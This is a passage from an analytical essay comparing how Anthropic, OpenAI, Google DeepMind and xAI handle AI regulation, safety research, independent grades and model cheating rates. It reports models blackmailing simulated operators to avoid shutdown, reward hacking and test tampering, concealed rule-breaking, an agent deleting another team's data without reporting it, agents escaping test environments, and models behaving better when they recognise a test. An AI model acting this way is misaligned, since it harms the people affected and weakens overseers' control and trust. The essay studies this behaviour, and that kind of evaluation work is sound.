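The White House had also acted, without a new statute. In its Accord on Super Intelligence, from autumn 2026, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed in September. A body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. Amodei cites the accord as progress, and it may be the best example of a voluntary Anthropic practice becoming an expectation for everyone. But an administration can withdraw an accord as easily as make one, and this administration has used its informal powers over AI companies unevenly.

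### Do OpenAI and Anthropic now want the same law?

OpenAI's autumn proposals overlap with Amodei's more than the two companies' statements did in 2025. OpenAI matched the pledge on embedded evaluators and wants developers to be required to document the safety of frontier training runs. In November it added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, to its own procedures. Mowshowitz's review of Amodei's essay has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Both companies now accept that rules should cover training as well as release, though neither SB 53 nor RAISE covers training much.

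But under OpenAI's proposal, a lab with a convincing safety case could continue training immediately, whereas Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay a lab however good its documents were. A law could include both rules. If AI research is accelerating as fast as METR thinks, the waiting period would slow the labs much more reliably, while OpenAI's rule might do more to improve the quality of their precautions.

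Anthropic also differs from OpenAI and Google on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, that urged Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*.

General agreement with regulation commits a lab to little. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI moved away from its earlier position more clearly than Anthropic did. The MONITOR Act would create roughly the licensing system that Altman once proposed, so OpenAI's response to it will be more informative than another blueprint.

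### Conviction or self-interest

Opponents of regulation attribute Anthropic's record to self-interest. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the company in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair reply to the DMV comparison but not to the accusation of regulatory capture, since an industry can thrive while shutting out newcomers.

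SB 53 and RAISE, both of which Anthropic supported, reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The companies most affected are Anthropic and three other large developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic would have been exempt in 2023. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them, and a small company that builds on a large one's model may well face some indirect costs. But a company that wanted to burden startups would have little reason to support a $500 million exemption.

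The theory better explains Anthropic's positions on open weights and China. Free models put pressure on Anthropic's prices, and restrictions on them or on Chinese labs would help the company whatever its motives. Some AI researchers suspect that its complaints about Chinese companies copying Claude are meant to get Chinese open models banned. The leaked draft's lower computing threshold partly fits the theory, since it would cover more developers than California's law.

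Amodei says Anthropic pushed for the strongest law it thought could pass. That explains fairly well what the company did up to mid-2026, when it supported SB 53, fought the moratorium and donated to Public First Action, all of which set it apart from larger rivals and annoyed the government. It doesn't explain the September draft, because a stronger bipartisan bill was already before Congress by then and Anthropic had no need to settle for less. Regulatory capture doesn't explain the draft either, because weak audits and a high bar for blocking models would have helped every large lab equally. Hashim and Mowshowitz suggest a likelier motive, that Anthropic wanted to limit what the government could do to it.

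Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a harder test of conviction. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version does, it would mainly restrict whichever company was ahead, which in November 2026 was Anthropic or OpenAI. If it applied to every developer's next model, it would tend to keep the leader ahead. Amodei says Anthropic will support bills or seek to amend them according to how well they fit his five principles. Its lobbyists' choice between the two versions would be worth watching.

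## Safety research, outside grades and model behaviour

A lab founded over fears about AI may study the dangers more than its rivals do without publishing more of what it finds or building better-behaved models. A lab can spend heavily on research that fails. It can look worse than a rival because it publishes its failures and the rival doesn't. Its models can also behave well simply because customers complained about the previous ones. Anthropic's reputation for safety owes a lot to its research and its long public reports, but the evidence on how its models behave is more mixed.

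### Papers, people and computing power

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found 80 on making AI unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorted them into nine approaches. The count is a rough guide to effort, since a short note counts as much as a two-year project. It also leaves out unpublished work, and companies have fair reasons to keep some safety work secret, such as to avoid showing attackers how a safeguard works.

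The institute also asked which subjects companies had a commercial reason to study, which is more helpful for judging motive. A lot of safety research improves the product. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind, and it helped make ChatGPT a success. The institute identified three neglected subjects that it did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study: models deliberately made to behave badly so that researchers can study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and designs meant to be safe from the start. Continued work on subjects like these is better evidence of a lab's founding concern than a large number of papers on following instructions.

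Staff numbers are harder to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 16 people at the company were still working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI, down from about 30. The same month, Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The first figure is a former employee's estimate, the second is a growth rate, and both depend on who counts as a safety researcher. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

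The best-known figure for computing power is from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything like that amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's total computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. The newest figure, the roughly 20% overhead for OpenAI's monitoring, is for guarding existing models, whereas the 2023 promise was for research.

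Anthropic may have put more effort into safety research in late 2026. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the six-week training delay wrote, in a summary of Amodei's November essay, that the company was also moving "a significant number of researchers" from capabilities to alignment and safety work. Experienced researchers are scarce, so a lasting move would be a sacrifice that set Anthropic apart from its rivals. But the commenter gave no number, and outsiders would need to know how many researchers worked on each side before and after. Headcounts are also a weaker measure of effort than they used to be, because if Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI development tasks, the company could move people to safety and partly replace them with more copies of Claude.

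### What they study

Anthropic is best known for interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings. A model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers, and each number helps represent many unrelated ideas. To separate these ideas, researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite the lists as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They then look at which texts activate a feature, and turn it up or down to see how the model's answers change. If a feature reliably represented deception, a developer could monitor that feature.

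Anthropic published results from this method on a version of Claude 3 in May 2024, using up to 34 million features. OpenAI published its own version for GPT-4 in June, with 16 million, and Google DeepMind released a large set of such tools for its free Gemma models in July. By the middle of 2024, all three labs were using Anthropic's favourite technique. Their approaches then diverged a little. Some of DeepMind's researchers gave the method lower priority in 2025, after simpler techniques did better at detecting harmful requests, while Amodei set a goal of being able to detect most problems in a model through interpretability by 2027. OpenAI put more weight on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, though researchers from all three companies signed a joint paper in July 2025 about how to keep such reasoning readable.

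The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute doubted both approaches because "detection is not prevention", and advised Anthropic to treat preventing bad behaviour as seriously as detecting it. The criticism has some force, because a company that finds signs of deception in a model it is about to sell still has to decide what to do about them, and Anthropic no longer has a rule that would make it stop.

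Anthropic has also kept up the kind of research that the think tank thought companies had little reason to do. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, describes a study for which the company intentionally created a reward-seeking version of Claude. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the research showed that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Such a finding is awkward for a company to publish about its own training methods, and Anthropic published it in August, a bad month for its reputation. But OpenAI does similar work. In 2025 it trained models on deliberately bad advice and used interpretability to find a feature behind the wider misbehaviour that followed.

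The three labs have also taken similar precautions against misuse. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The gap between Anthropic and the two other leading labs has therefore narrowed on both research topics and safeguards. There is much less sign of this at xAI, another safety-motivated lab.

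### Testing each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and in August each published its findings. Both relaxed some of the outer safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for obedience to a developer's instructions over a user's, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's training), made-up facts and scheming.

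Neither company's models did clearly better. Anthropic reported that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, a finding that is easier to believe because it didn't favor Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were much too willing to help simulated users with tasks such as planning attacks. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed developers' instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions of fact, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time when it was unsure, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made up more answers.

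The last result shows how much a ranking depends on whether the tester penalises false answers, which would favour Claude, or unhelpful refusals, which would favour OpenAI's models.

The exercise had other limits. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as explaining that the tests put models in difficult, simulated situations, often over long conversations, and did not measure ordinary use. Each lab also knew its own models far better than its rival's and had developed its tests largely on them, so Anthropic warned against reading the results as an exact comparison. OpenAI released GPT-5 about three weeks before the reports came out, so some results were already dated. Still, it was unusual for companies competing for the same customers to give each other material for an unflattering report, and Google and Meta did not take part.

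### Four years of grades in two

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has issued four editions of its index since late 2024. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, which five of them answered. Seven experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They graded against absolute standards and chose their own weights for the 37 indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

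| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 0.54 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The latest grades are a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ for Meta and an F for xAI. Anthropic has come first every time, but its lead over OpenAI has more than halved. Anthropic's own score rose over the period, so the gap narrowed because OpenAI improved faster, which is the kind of convergence Anthropic says it wants. But nearly all of the narrowing had happened by December 2025, and Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is slightly larger than it was at the start. xAI has fallen much further behind, and Meta, which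 came to AI from another business, has overtaken it, the opposite of what one would expect from the founders' stated motives.

Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C in the latest edition reflected a difference of 0.03 points. The institute changes some indicators and reviewers between editions. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A lab can also improve its safety work without raising its score, because reviewers may expect more care as models become more dangerous.

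The graders also have some connection to the disputes they are judging. One of the seven is the president of Encode, the advocacy group where Calvin works. Two of the indicators are whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised and whether it answered the institute's survey. These indicators are minor parts of the score, but they measure agreement with the institute as well as safety.

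The index largely rewards disclosure, which is a bigger problem for comparing labs. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, where Anthropic earned its best grade, a B+, partly for publishing the instructions it gives Claude and a description of how Claude should behave. The reviewers also relied on published evidence in the other areas, so a company would get little credit for careful work it kept secret. The scores for written safety frameworks have the same weakness, though the index grades cover much more. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a given model performs.

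The "existential safety" grade covers a company's plans and research for preventing AI from ending human civilisation. Anthropic's founders talked about this danger more than any other, but their company got a D+, the same grade as OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. Months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that every company got Ds and Fs in the same area. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the reviewers had found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it.

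The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link between its technology and an American strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If he is right about the red lines, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rules out much less than many people would assume.

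The Future of Life Institute named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic, as companies whose leaders' reassuring words did not match their conduct. But it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it missed the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic's misleading letter to Congress about them and the leaked draft bill, as well as the pauses and the outside evaluators. The next edition will be a better guide to whether Anthropic still deserves to be left off the list.

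### How often the models cheat

A grade for a company's policies is only indirect evidence of how its models behave. One way to measure that behaviour is to see how often the models cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of AI, describes agents that write the expected answers straight into their code or tamper with the automated tests that check their work. Some do so after reasoning explicitly about how to fool the grader. Cheating on a coding task is a small matter in itself, but a model that breaks rules to reach its goal and hides it is showing, on a small scale, the behaviour that the founders of these labs feared.

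In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned, and it never prompted a model to cheat. Another AI system checked each model's reasoning and actions for violations. It may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

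Models from the two safety-motivated labs differed mainly in how they came to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but rationalised exceptions to them.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan has run on 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another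 team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Did founders cite AI's dangers? | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | No | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Yes | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | No | 18.6% |
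| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Yes | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | No | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that founding motives matter. xAI and OpenAI were both founded with safety as a motive, yet their models are near opposite ends of the table. Anthropic comes second to OpenAI, which its founders left. Founding motives also can't explain differences between one company's models, and Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than the gap between Google's best model and Anthropic's worst.

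A model's age seems to matter more. Anthropic cut its models' cheating rate by about 10 percentage points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reducing cheating isn't a commercial sacrifice, because it makes the product better for businesses that hand their files to an agent and don't want it to take shortcuts. OpenAI had an extra reason after July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test.

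The exact order at the top is uncertain. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which suggests about 125 runs per model. If so, only about four runs separate GPT-6.2 Astra from Fable 5.2. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance.

Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it tests. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety committee. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, but an OpenAI model came first, so it would be good for another group to repeat the test.

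Other tests rank the labs differently. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against attacks hidden in web pages or documents that an agent reads. But GPT-6.2 Astra was better than Gemini 4 Neon at refusing to help with chemical weapons, complying with 1.4% of single attempts compared with Gemini's 5.7%. An overall ranking would therefore depend on which dangers one worries about.

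### When the model knows it is a test

A low score may also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour could go unnoticed before release.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions included a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan had found the two models level. Some of Fable 5.2's remaining cheating was also harder to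 spot, because it described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It shows why the outcome is the hardest of the three things to compare, but not that Gray Swan's figure for Fable is too low or that OpenAI's models are any different. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that a lab's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the published tests.

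Real incidents avoid this problem, but outsiders usually learn of them only when someone chooses to report them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May. The outside investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and concentrated on a single week in July. Anthropic found its own three cases only by searching its records, so counting known incidents would penalise the labs that look for them.

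Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies are now expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the evaluators are. Evaluators with the same access at every lab could start to tell good behaviour from good disclosure. So far, no law requires labs to give them that access.

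## Rivals copying the careful lab

A careful lab can directly make only its own models safer, but Anthropic's founders expected rivals to copy their precautions. This theory, called the "race to the top", is a large part of why they build frontier models at all. Their case therefore depends more on whether other labs follow them than on whether Claude cheats slightly more or less than OpenAI's models.

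In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes several ways a careful lab could influence the rest of the industry. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes other companies to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

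He gives the most detail on recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he says, and many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks these candidates to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

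This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them will want to know why. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance, though he thinks the effects are usually good. Recruiting pressure should also work best for practices that are easy to adopt, because a company will match a practice only if doing so is less of a burden than losing the candidates. The pressure weakens if nearly all the most worried researchers join Anthropic, since a rival may then give up on them and hire people who don't ask about such practices.

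Amodei admits that all this works best for a leading lab, whose lead also speeds up the field.

### Who adopted what, and when

| Practice | First mover among these labs | Others | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; nine more by November 2025 | METR's proposal, the Seoul commitments |
| Stronger safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind by August 2025 | Models at all three reached similar abilities |
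| Regular public risk reports | Anthropic, February 2026 | No structured equivalent at first | SB 53 and the EU code require similar reports to authorities |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, pledge on 12 September 2026 | OpenAI, pledge within hours, pilot announced on 16 November | The Hugging Face attack, the White House accord |
| Safety cases for training | OpenAI, proposal on 28 September 2026, procedures in November | – | OpenAI's own incidents |

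Anthropic has a strong claim to have led on safety frameworks. GovAI describes it as the first company to publish one and says many others modelled theirs on Anthropic's. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind after eight. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that sharply criticises the policy's 2026 rewrite, still credits the original with influencing both companies.

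But the idea was not Anthropic's alone. Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite, worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote it. The British government asked leading labs for their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and OpenAI said in October that it was working on one. OpenAI might well have published something similar without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and in vaguer terms.

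A more obvious cause of most of the later frameworks is a promise that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul meeting. Seven of the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues listed in November 2025 had announced theirs that year, mostly around the time of the Paris summit. Companies that were simply copying an admired rival would probably not have published so close together. Still, a deadline doesn't guarantee compliance, and six of the original 16, including IBM and Mistral, were not on the list.

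The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. Most of the frameworks already existed, so those rules can't have required them, although companies may have seen regulation coming. The timing weakens the suggestion in *Two Anthropics* that the early frameworks are alike because of shared regulatory pressure.

The Seoul commitments were not fully independent of Anthropic either. They asked companies to set thresholds for severe risks and say what they would do if they reached them, much as Anthropic had done eight months earlier. If Anthropic's example helped governments decide what to ask for, other companies copied it indirectly. The same could be true of the laws, since GovAI says the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

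Labs can adopt each other's published techniques without government involvement. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers described a set of classifiers that screen both users' requests and a model's answers. Anthropic began using this approach in May to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it says some other companies have since built similar classifiers. Those companies also had worrying test results of their own, so Anthropic's paper may have only sped up their work, rather than persuaded them to do it.

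### Risk reports

Rivals were slower to copy Anthropic's risk reports. The company published a forerunner covering its new safeguards in May 2025 and made regular reports part of its policy in February 2026. GovAI wrote soon afterwards that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

GovAI also points out that the information in the reports broadly matches what SB 53 and the EU code require companies to tell the authorities. Anthropic stood out by publishing so much of it. If OpenAI or Google began doing the same, copying would be a fairly good explanation, since they could obey the law without publishing as much.

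Similarity alone is weak evidence that one lab copied another. For example, Anthropic had already published its separate compliance framework when OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI may have looked at Anthropic's version, but it had to deal with the same laws and would probably have written something similar anyway.

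### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a lab follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the lab's finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

This practice offers the clearest evidence of copying in the table. Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September, and Altman matched the pledge within hours. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the wider call to slow down by Monday. Nine weeks after the pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups for a pilot (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and set out rules on conflicts of interest, on-site access and publication. No law required any of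 this, and Altman was publicly answering a specific proposal.

But both companies had been moving in this direction. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, along with private information about how they monitored AI. The companies could decide which of that private information METR published.

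According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all worked closely with METR on the project. Anthropic let a tester work inside the company for three weeks. He imagined that he was an evil Claude and looked for ways to set up a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught. METR's work thus helped lead to embedded evaluators, as it had to the frameworks, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

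The Hugging Face attack gave both labs another reason to act. Amodei cites it as one of the two things that convinced him of the need to slow down, while OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's investigations of the attack as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. The White House accord then pushed all the labs in the same direction. It might explain why OpenAI carried out its pledge, but Altman had already made the pledge by then. The attack and METR's earlier work probably made OpenAI willing to accept evaluators, and Anthropic's pledge then influenced when OpenAI committed and what it promised.

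### OpenAI's safety cases

In a safety case, the developer breaks the broad claim that a system is safe into smaller claims that others can check. For example, to argue that a training run is safe, the developer might claim that the model cannot reach the internet and support this with the results of attempts to break out. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering.

The guidelines OpenAI proposed during its September pause covered technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. In November, OpenAI made them part of its procedures, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

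OpenAI could have adopted this without Anthropic's example. Bengio and colleagues noted in November 2025 that several leading developers already referred to safety cases in their frameworks, and Google DeepMind's framework called for safety case reviews before some public releases. Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the work of a junior researcher, but GovAI notes that the 2026 rewrite dropped this promise and only recommended a similar argument to the industry. Seven months later, OpenAI was working towards something close to the affirmative case Anthropic had dropped.

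OpenAI's own incidents are a more likely cause. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI cut off staff access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. All of this happened well before Amodei's September essay.

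### When Anthropic followed

OpenAI published a long "system card" on the risks of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published a shorter model card for Claude 2 that July. Both built on a format that Google researchers had proposed in 2018. Google also separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry a year before Anthropic did. Last summer, OpenAI disclosed a training pause before Anthropic did, and it used the word "pacing" in the title of its August post on the subject, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay.

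These cases fit the idea of a race to the top, in which good practices can spread from any lab. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better precautions, and GovAI encourages other companies to make the same promise. But the more often good practices start at OpenAI or Google, the less the industry needs a lab founded to set an example.

### Do rivals also copy the speed?

Mowshowitz accepts that rivals respond to Anthropic, but he objects that they respond to its speed as well as its care, and that its care is not good enough to make up for that.

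Amodei could reply that the others would race anyway, but that is harder to argue for someone who believes that rivals watch Anthropic closely and copy it. Both could be true if the other labs are already moving as fast as they can but still have room to improve their precautions. Yet the labs have kept signing larger computing deals, which suggests that they had room to speed up. The fact that rivals released something after Anthropic did is also weak evidence that they copied it, for safety frameworks and powerful models alike. Someone who credits Anthropic with the frameworks that followed its own should at least consider blaming it for some of the powerful models that came after its own.

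*Two Anthropics* proposes comparing how quickly capabilities spread with how quickly rivals adopt safety practices, and in May 2026 it judged that capabilities were spreading faster. Later events mostly support this. OpenAI roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's record score eight days after that model's release, but took nine weeks to announce its first embedded evaluators. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI began work on its model long before it saw Anthropic's, though it had also worked with outside testers for years.

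### Safety as a business advantage

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, calls some of Anthropic's safety conduct anticompetitive. The charge is strongest against coordination between labs, which competition law may forbid. Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and he accepts that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. Expensive precautions can also keep newcomers out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* makes this point about the 20% overhead for OpenAI's monitoring.

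The objection is much weaker against precautions that Anthropic takes alone, because rivals can ignore them and try to win its customers. Even a rule that reduces competition may be worth having. Aircraft certification, for example, favours large manufacturers, but few people would want to fly in an uncertified aircraft. Ball's charge is a good reason to have someone other than the leading labs decide how strict the rules should be.

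In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. The government issued its export control directive after someone apparently got past Fable's guardrails, and Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. Thompson asks why a lab that feared Mythos would release Fable, or fight a government that was doing what the lab claimed to want. He finds this behaviour understandable in a business whose lead disappears when cheaper models catch up, but he considers Anthropic unusual in how it justifies such conduct.

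Thompson himself accepts that Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos was justified. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms at serious risk to its business, which is hard to explain as commercial self-interest. But Thompson's theory is difficult to test, because a company convinced of its own good intentions could either make a sacrifice or excuse itself from one. Rivals can also easily copy the justification, since any lab can call itself the most responsible.

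### Weaker promises can spread too

GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing, without adding the risk reports and public goals that Anthropic offered in exchange. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

Some of the loosening came earlier, since Google and OpenAI had both made their promises depend partly on rivals by April 2025. They can't have copied a document from 2026, but they could have copied the wider exception that Anthropic gave itself in October 2024. As with the framework, the evidence is that Anthropic published first and the others followed within months. METR is again an alternative explanation, because its 2023 proposal had suggested that companies leave themselves room to continue if reckless rivals did.

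### Separating copying from common causes

The most direct evidence would be company emails or minutes in which OpenAI's managers discussed candidates they had lost over a particular practice and then decided to adopt it. Amodei could help by naming the practices and companies he has in mind.

Without such records, researchers could compare companies that lose many candidates to Anthropic with companies that lose few. If recruits drive the copying, the companies that lose many should adopt Anthropic's practices sooner. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic for many of the same researchers, published frameworks well before Amazon or Cohere. But they also had more capable models, which gave them more reason to write one. There are probably too few frontier labs to tell the two explanations apart reliably.

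The details of a practice can also help show whether one lab copied another. Two labs that write policies for the same law will cover the same risks, but they are unlikely to invent the same unusual threshold or procedure independently. Meta offers another comparison, since eWeek notes that its models had also reached real organisations' systems during tests. If such incidents alone lead labs to bring in embedded evaluators, Meta should do so about as readily as OpenAI did.

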